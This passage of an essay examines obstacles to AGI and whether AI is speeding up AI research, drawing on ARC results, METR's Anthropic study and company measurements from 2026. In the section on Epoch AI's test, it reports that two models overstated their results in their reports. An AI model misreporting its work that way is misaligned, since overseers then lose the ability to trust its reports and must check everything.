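The September model also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This counts against the claim that AI can't learn from little experience. Efficiency matters to ARC Prize because it defines AGI as acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

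The model's method gives Marcus's view some support. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of what was happening. So symbols seem to help, but a neural network came up with them by itself. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tried a more purely symbolic approach, a program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. That is impressive for the price but far below 91.25%.

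These tests are narrower than the name "AGI" suggests. Their puzzles use a few basic concepts, such as objects and counting, and a company can generate any number of similar games for practice. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, aimed at what it calls the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas. Models may well fail it at first, but they mastered the last two tests so quickly that a low initial score would be weak evidence that an obstacle is permanent.

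### Staying reliable through long work

LeCun has made a simple mathematical case that language models can't be trusted with long tasks. If a model goes wrong at each step with probability e, and can't recover, the chance that it gets through n steps is:

(1 − e)^n

A system with an independent 1% chance of failing at each step would complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. In his 2023 talks, LeCun presented this compounding of errors as a flaw in any system that writes one word after another.

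The weak point in LeCun's argument is the assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake. If the model notices and repairs 95% of its mistakes, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.05%, and it completes 1,000 steps about 61% of the time. Models in 2025 were erratic at repairing mistakes. Sutskever described asking one to fix a bug and watching it introduce a second. When he complained, it brought back the first. But models have improved. On LeCun's formula, halving the effective error rate doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's measure of that length, the time horizon, has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which implies that the effective error rate on its mostly software tasks has been halving about that often.

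High reliability is further away. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's data roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of work. If so, a model that finishes half of all 27-hour tasks would finish 99% only of tasks that take a person about 23 minutes:

27 hours × log2(1 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.39 hours ≈ 23 minutes

The model would need another six doublings in task length to reach a 99% success rate on 27-hour tasks, which would take about 22 months on the present trend. This suggests that unreliability is an obstacle that can be overcome, although a large one. It is also a good reason to expect AI to be able to do a job some time before companies would trust it to work unsupervised.

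### Work that no computer can check

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

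Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem for which nobody could predict a solution date, because it needed insight, but an AI can now supply much of that insight.

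This was one of many such results. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples, which may be easier to find by brute-force search, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results in the past decade.

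How much this tells us about other work depends on how well that work can be checked. When a computer can reject every faulty step, a model can try thousands of approaches and keep one that passes. The same check helps in training. As Sutskever explained to Patel, in reinforcement learning a model attempts a problem, its solution is graded, and the grade is used to adjust every action that led to the solution. Without a grade, the model learns nothing from the attempt. Nobody has a program like Lean that can check a business plan or a decision about which research question is worth a year's work.

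Not everything in mathematics can be checked either, since somebody has to choose the approach. Alpöge guided Claude's approach at first, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). According to Faisal, the organisers of the ARC contest cautiously take the result to mean that the leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. People would still have to choose the problems and formalise them.

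Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote for one of their tests. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. The chasm could grow even while AI improves at both kinds of task, as long as it improves faster at the kind a computer can grade. METR's November results show some improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

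Part of this obstacle is cost. Suppose an expert who charges $200 an hour takes two hours to judge a research proposal. A hundred thousand judgments would cost $40 million, about a thousandth of what Anthropic spends on compute in a year. The harder part is that experts disagree about which proposals are good, and it may take five years to find out who was right, however much money is available.

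People can learn without waiting for the final result. A teenager learning to drive knows right away that a turn went badly. Sutskever calls this sense a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the end. He thinks better value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that a developer could get the same results more slowly without them. If he's right, better value functions would save time but aren't the missing idea.

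At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, made a bet whose outcome depends on this gap. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. One is learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and another is turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the results of 2026, both look within reach. But three of the others are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage needs at least one of these three to reach eight, and only a panel of human judges can decide whether AI has done it.

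### Acting in the physical world

LeCun thinks text teaches AI too little about how the world behaves. He wants systems with a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, since nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. His proposed design therefore predicts a simplified description of the scene that omits such details. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build this at his own company.

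Sutskever told Patel that robots can become dexterous with enough practice in simulation, but that teaching a robot a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person learns it seemed very far off. A company can run a simulated robot at a thousand times normal speed, but a thousand hours of real practice take a thousand robots an hour or one robot six weeks, and some of the robots will break things.

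Driverless cars show that money can buy a lot of progress and still leave problems that may take a long time to solve. Waymo's analysis of 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Even so, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). A person with ten hours of driving lessons might have recognized the closure from the cones.

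Forecasters who expected robots to fold laundry as well as people by 2021 were wrong, but that ability may come soon. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI-controlled robots to do such chores at roughly human speed during 2027. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

Most of these forecasts, though, don't depend on robotics. If AGI means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, it doesn't need robots, except perhaps for laboratory science. Slow progress in robotics would delay the automation of the economy much more than it would delay AGI.

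### What a missing idea would do to the date

The number of missing ideas matters a great deal. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding any one of them, and work on them all at once:

| Ideas still missing | Chance of finding them all in two years | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 65% |
| Three | 0.7% | 28% |
| Six | Under 0.01% | 8% |

The 10% is made up, but other figures would show the same pattern. One missing idea would make most forecasts for 2027 or 2028 implausible, but a ten-year forecast would still be reasonable. Six missing ideas would make AGI within the decade very unlikely. Sutskever speaks of one underlying principle of learning, and the same idea could well solve both learning on the job and learning from few examples. Someone who regards each obstacle as a separate research problem should expect AGI much later than someone who thinks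 the obstacles share a solution, even if both consider each obstacle equally hard.

The rate of discovery may also rise. Daniel Kokotajlo told Patel that once AI has automated AI research, weaknesses such as the need for so much data will "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly over whether AI can keep speeding up its own development on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence yet to expect it.

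## Could AI that does AI research make the funding condition matter less?

AI that does research could make human-level AI less dependent on growing budgets, because each dollar spent on computing would buy more progress. By late 2026 AI seemed to be speeding up research at some of the leading companies, perhaps by a lot. But those companies were also multiplying their compute every year, so nobody has yet seen whether the speed-up would last on a flat budget.

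### How progress could continue without more money

The optimistic argument has four steps:

1. AI does some of the work of AI researchers, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The company therefore finds better methods sooner, without spending more.
3. Better methods get more capable AI out of the same chips, and let the company run more copies of it.
4. Those AIs find the next improvements sooner, and the cycle repeats.

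Whitfill and colleagues model progress as following compute, and they deliberately left out the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If that loop is strong enough, effective compute could keep growing even if the company bought no more chips.

Whether AI that does AI research could make funding matter less depends partly on how quickly discoveries get harder, since researchers tend to make the easy ones first. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of methods takes twice as much research as the last, and also doubles the AI labour that the same chips can provide. If research needed only labour, every doubling would take equally long, and progress would stay steady on a flat budget. If the AIs also got smarter, so that each doubling more than doubled the useful labour, progress would accelerate.

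### Why chips might still hold it back

The main objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company gets ten times as many researchers and no new chips, most of them will be waiting for chips. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. On a fixed budget, a company has to take that computing power from something else.

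Labour can replace some compute. A researcher who is short of chips can think harder about which experiment to run, test ideas on smaller models or write more efficient code. How much this helps makes an enormous difference to the argument, as a simple example shows. Let L be labour and C be compute, both starting at 1, and suppose they matter equally. The speed of research could be:

- (L + C) ÷ 2, if labour is a perfect replacement for compute
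- √(L × C), if it is a fairly good one
- 2LC ÷ (L + C), if it is a poor one
- the smaller of L and C, if it can't replace compute at all

| How well labour replaces compute | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | Time for four doublings of methods on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 5.5 | 50.5 | 34 months |
| Fairly well | 3.2 | 10 | 43 months |
| Poorly | 1.8 | 2.0 | 57 months |
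| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 90 months |

The last column assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that, as before, each doubling requires twice as much research as the last and doubles the AI labour. AI researchers save a lot of time in the first three rows, but progress still slows down in all of them. In the "fairly well" row, each doubling of methods would have to quadruple the useful labour to keep progress from slowing. That is conceivable, because better methods can make AIs smarter as well as cheaper. In the "poorly" row, research can never go more than twice as fast, however many brilliant AIs the company has.

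Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate which case is closest to reality, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour was a good substitute for compute in their basic model, but a very poor one when they accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models. The same data can therefore support either side, and the data end before AI was doing much of the research.

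Later calculations mostly assume the "fairly well" case or something near it. For instance, in the formula that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. If that assumption is wrong, AI researchers could hit a limit that the formula leaves out.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed look at whether AI is speeding up research comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team also saw scores for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team didn't have unrestricted access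 to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, and by about 29 points a year after that. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR analysed the data in other ways, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That lower result might mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Overall, METR concluded that the speed-up was about two, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The tests mostly cover well-specified tasks, so research with less clear goals may not have sped up as much.

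METR then guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. In the interviews, one researcher said AI made him willing to try more ideas, because some used to take a day or two just to code and get running as an experiment. Another interviewee gave agents ten ideas at once. But researchers described only "signs of life" of AI making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, and it couldn't yet do so.

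Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted some material, including estimates of how quickly methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anyone can check the 1.9 against a published graph, but there is much less public evidence for the 80%.

METR has some independence from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

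Anthropic had an interest in both high and low estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research. It was about to sell shares, so it benefited from looking fast, but a low estimate would keep it below its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it reaches when AI plausibly doubles the pace. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document expressed less confidence and called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

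### How a speed-up of 1.9 becomes 1.7

Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much faster AI alone was making progress. They concluded from METR's report that the answer was 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A simple way to get that number is to take the extra speed, 0.9, and credit 80% of it to AI:

1 + (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.7

Both inputs are uncertain, and it is easy to see how much they matter:

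| Total speed-up | If AI causes 80% of the extra | If AI causes 44% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The 44% comes from Tadepalli, who thinks extra chips deserve much of the credit.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress would mean that AI had made researchers far more than 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) works through the case where AI doubles the pace of overall progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

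Cotra reasons that capability depends on training compute as well as methods. If training compute normally provides half of capability growth and keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. If it provides a third, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about METR's figures.

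Methods in turn depend on both labour and experiments. In the "fairly well" case, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so her final estimate is roughly ten times as much. Anthropic's staff say informally that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

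This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because staff have overestimated such gains before and Cotra's tenfold figure assumes that experiments didn't get a large extra boost from new chips. If Anthropic had increased its experimental compute as much as its labour, by the same formula two or three times as much compute and labour would have been enough, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make.

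However, if she's right about the tenfold gain and chips didn't provide it, labour must substitute fairly well for compute. If it substituted poorly, research could go at most twice as fast, as the earlier table shows, and couldn't have produced methods two and a half times as quickly.

### Did more chips cause the speed-up?

Tadepalli gets his lower share for AI from Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company buys K times the experimental compute to match, progress rises by:

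K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Measured by the exponents, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI labour and 36% to compute, with the other 20% due to some other cause.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. It also expected no serious shortage of experimental compute over the next year. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic can avoid a shortage by buying more compute, so we couldn't infer from METR's forecast what would happen on a flat budget.

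His split depends on chips staying about as easy to get. If a company has to pay more and more for each extra batch, or take chips away from paying customers, it will add fewer, and AI's share will be larger. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, gives his own estimate that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. That seems steep, although chips were scarce in 2026.

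Some people doubt that AI agents doing research contributed much to Anthropic's acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same a year later. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's jump, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later, in which case its acceleration is weak evidence that AI contributed to the research.

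It's a good objection, and the public evidence can't settle it, though METR may have seen data that does. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. In that case, the acceleration that AI might have caused would be smaller, but still substantial.

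Some experts had expected much less. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### What the companies measure themselves

All of the figures in this part come from companies that are selling AI or raising money, and each company measures something different.

In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning AI that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as measures of code and experiments.

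By October, OpenAI's agents were completing an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that people also changed which tasks they gave the agents. The rise may therefore reflect better agents, or researchers learning which tasks to avoid giving them. Success also varied widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

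*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI estimated the agents did three days of work for every day by a human researcher. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. But running time doesn't measure the quality of the work, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about poor judgment and "AI slop".

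OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in return for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If that means six people with agents get as much done as ten without, each person is about 1.7 times as productive:

10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7

That is far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. The two companies asked different questions, and people might have been reluctant to lose colleagues for other reasons. But in the "fairly well" case, a 1.7-fold gain in labour would make research only about 30% faster on the same chips.

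Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how much human working time they take. Claude itself made some of the ratings, which is a weakness.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it would explain only a modest gain. If Claude took over 26% of the work and needed no supervision, people could get the same total work done about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to save 90% of their time, and most of that saving would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

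Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment, which suggests that money still mattered a great deal.

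Then on November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). AI may have become much more useful in the weeks between the October report and this interview. But he was speaking after several successful releases, when it is easy to sound optimistic, while the October report included measurements.

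### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until about February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If loss was measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

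AI systems that do research could have caused this, but there's a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI got a one-time gain from applying a backlog of human ideas, and it also fixed its problems and used many chips it hadn't been able to put to good use before.

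OpenAI's interviews partly support gw. The researchers said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. By this account, AI's contribution to ideas came after the bend in the graph. It is still some evidence against the view that ideas will remain a human job, and one researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage over AI would last.

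The data may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which could affect comparisons between old and new models.

Loss is an incomplete guide to capability. Kaplan (2026), who publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss leaves out everything a model learns from later reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

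OpenAI's capability scores show no change in trend to match the one in its pretraining loss. On December 5 METR suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide an improvement in pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. So far, the loss data show that pretraining improved suddenly, but not who or what caused the improvement.

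### What happens when AI has to do the research alone

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two models that hadn't seen the human method could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports, a serious fault in a researcher because somebody then has to check everything. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of AI's ability to invent methods.

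In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both.

These are small tests. Epoch AI used one method, Kirgis and colleagues used two questions, and a few thousand dollars is only what a couple of OpenAI's researchers spend on AI in a day. The models were also older than the best ones available in December. But the failures fit METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to training by itself. They also don't conflict with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because people there still choose the ideas and check the results.

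An AI that mostly carries out human ideas speeds up research until people run short of good ideas or of chips to test them on. For progress to continue on a flat budget, AI would have to get much better at choosing which experiments to run on the available chips. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues come closest to measuring that skill, and it is the one the models were worst at.

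## Do teams split between narrow products and general research advance slowly?

Small teams that sell narrow AI products to pay for research on general intelligence probably advance more slowly than they would with direct research funding. Customers take up the teams' time and influence what they build. But nobody has compared such teams with similar ones that did no commercial work, and many of the teams that sold products would otherwise have had no money at all. The claim doesn't fit today's leading companies well, because they sell the general models they are trying to improve.

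### What Goertzel and Voss reported

Ben Goertzel's company Novamente supported itself from 2001 to 2006 with an "unholy variety of software consulting gigs", he told Nason (2007) in *Ben Goertzel*. The work ranged from biology to finance, and some of it used pieces of the AGI system he was building in his spare time. Customers included the US National Institutes of Health and the Army's intelligence command. Goertzel said they needed fairly simple tools for finding patterns or analysing language, and none wanted to fund the long, difficult job of building a system that could understand itself.

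By 2010, Ben Goertzel's group had built about 40% of his AGI design, largely the parts that client projects needed. He pointed out that 40% of a brain doesn't do 40% of what a whole brain does. Ten years later, he was running SingularityNET and said that building a commercial platform had taken effort away from AGI.

Peter Voss took on commercial work more deliberately. In 2009 he planned to fund AGI from call-centre software, and he has alternated between research and business ever since. Voss writes in *The Secret is Out* that around 2019 his team had an AGI prototype that gave impressive demonstrations. The team then turned the technology into a call-centre product and, to make it reliable quickly, added many hand-written rules about language, logic and business. He calls this stepping into the "Narrow AI Trap (with eyes wide open)". The commercial version has earned more than $100 million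 in revenue. In late 2024 the company went back to AGI, and the team removed the rules.

Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that people want to show progress as quickly as possible, and that the quickest way is often for a programmer to work out the answer and write it into the system. The system then performs well without getting better at working things out for itself.

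### How divided work could slow a team down

Most simply, a team that also builds narrow products has fewer hours for general research. If a research project needs ten years of a team's full attention and gets 40% of it, it will take 25 years. A forecast of AGI within a decade could fail for this reason alone, even if the forecaster was right about the design.

Switching between jobs can waste time too, though less than people often assume. Wheelwright and Clark (1992), in *Revolutionizing Product Development*, reported how much of their time engineers spent on useful work when they had different numbers of projects. The first two columns below give their approximate figures, and the others follow from them:

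| Projects per engineer | Time spent on useful work | Useful time per project | Time to finish each project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | Normal |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 1.75 times as long |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 3.5 times as long |
| 5 | 35% | 7% | 10 times as long |

Engineers with two projects got more done in total than those with one, presumably because they could turn to the second when they were stuck on the first. A team with one product and one research project may therefore lose little to switching, although the research gets only 40% of each engineer's time instead of the 70% it would get alone. Novamente had clients in at least four fields, which seems closer to the cases at the bottom of the table. The figures measure hours, though, and switching may hurt research more than engineering if research needs long stretches of concentration.

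Better evidence that juggling tasks causes delay comes from a very different job. In *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015) studied Italian judges who were assigned cases by lottery and so couldn't pick the easy ones. Judges who kept more cases open at once took longer to get through the same workload.

Some of the delay would occur even if switching between projects wasted no time. Suppose a programmer has two jobs that each need 100 days. If the programmer does one after the other, they are finished on day 100 and day 200. If the programmer alternates between them every day, they are finished on day 199 and day 200, so one job is finished 99 days later and the other no earlier. In an earlier paper, the same three economists suggested that people juggle projects partly because clients and bosses each press for their own job to be started, as can happen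 at a consulting firm with several impatient customers.

Customers also influence which parts of a system a team builds. James March explained why in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Getting better at what an organisation already does (exploitation) pays off sooner and more reliably than trying things that may not work (exploration). An organisation that learns from its results therefore comes to favour exploitation, even when exploration would be worth more in the long run.

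March simulated an organisation whose members learned from its shared beliefs, while the organisation updated those beliefs by copying members who knew better. When members adopted the shared beliefs quickly, everybody soon agreed and learning stopped. The organisation ended up knowing more when they adopted them slowly, because unusual ideas survived long enough for it to find the good ones. An AGI team that has to agree on whatever works for this month's client could lose its unusual ideas in the same way as the fast-learning organisation. But March also thought that pure exploration would leave an organisation with lots of undeveloped ideas and not much skill at any of them.

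Hand-written rules cause a different problem. The team gets better at writing them and the product improves, but the program gets no better at learning. For example, a rule that makes a program ask for an account number when a caller wants to cancel might work well for a phone company. It wouldn't help the program learn how an airline handles cancellations, so the programmers would have to write more rules. If the team later returns to general intelligence, it has to remove the rules, as Voss's team did.

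A team without customers can also be drawn away from general research. Voss and Jovanović point out that academics need publications and that companies like to beat humans at games to raise money. An early AGI system would do very badly on most existing benchmarks, so researchers who care about their scores have a reason to work on something else. Giving a team enough money to ignore customers would therefore remove only some of the pressure to do narrow work.

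### What a team gets from selling products

Products bring in money that can pay for research. Suppose a firm has no investors and each of its consultants brings in 25% more than they cost. Four consultants can then pay for one researcher, so a firm of ten people can afford two researchers. If each consultant brought in twice what they cost, the firm could afford five.

Ten researchers paid by a donor would do much more than two, but without a donor, the alternative to two is none. Goertzel compares his progress with what he could have done with proper funding, and by that standard the consulting slowed him a great deal. Without the consulting income, however, the project might have ended.

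Customers can also supply data that improves general-purpose systems, and find problems that researchers wouldn't have thought to test for. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI took requests that customers had typed into its early models, paid people to write good answers and rank the models' attempts, and trained on the results. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

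Even a narrow problem can lead to a general method. The transformer came from researchers at Google, who tested it mainly on machine translation, a service Google already offered to the public. Goertzel told Nason that building narrow programs can teach researchers a lot, but he disagreed with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought it possible to reach AGI by piecing together solutions to many small problems. The transformer fits neither view neatly, because a single design that worked for translation turned out to work for many other tasks, without anyone having to combine separate solutions.

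### Why the founders' accounts are weak evidence

Goertzel and Voss know their own companies better than anyone, and their accounts are plausible, but they are explaining why they haven't built AGI, and a lack of time is a much more comfortable explanation than a flawed design. Goertzel judged other people's work more harshly, telling Nason in 2007 that most past AGI projects had gone wrong "for purely conceptual reasons" rather than because of a lack of funding or poor hardware. Conceptual problems could also explain why he hasn't built AGI himself.

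In the same interview he also said that a singularity by 2020 should be "patently achievable" if people put a concerted focus on it. That condition is as hard to check as "if people really try".

Both founders had periods with less commercial work, and they didn't produce AGI then either. Goertzel had 45 people on AGI research at Webmind, but the company had more than 120 staff and was still split between products and research.

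Voss's firm has been working only on AGI since late 2024. A little over a year later, he reported that the system had roughly the language and reasoning of a three- to four-year-old, and that the team was working on the abilities of a child a year older. The work had taken less than ten person-years, which is little labor for that much progress if the milestones are sound. But he tests the system partly with his own benchmarks, and he now says his biggest problem is having only 12 people. He wants about 50 more to finish within 18 to 24 months.

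At $250,000 a year each, 50 people would cost $25 million over two years, a quarter of the commercial version's revenue to date. Most of that revenue presumably went on running the business. Still, the company, which had complained of the narrow AI trap, now has focus but needs the kind of money its narrow product used to bring in.

A proper test would also count focused teams that made little progress. Vicarious and Numenta both set out to do ambitious basic research inspired by the brain, and by late 2025 neither had turned much of it into successful products, let alone built AGI. Few people cite them as a warning against focus. Slow progress may also be what causes teams to split their efforts, since investors lose interest when research goes badly and the team then turns to consulting.

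### What happened at the larger laboratories

Google's two large AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, were about as close to a fair comparison as the industry has produced. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and let it spend years on research without a major product of its own, while Google Brain worked more closely with the rest of the company. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which by 2020 could predict the shapes of many proteins very accurately. Google Brain and neighbouring teams at Google developed the transformer in 2017.

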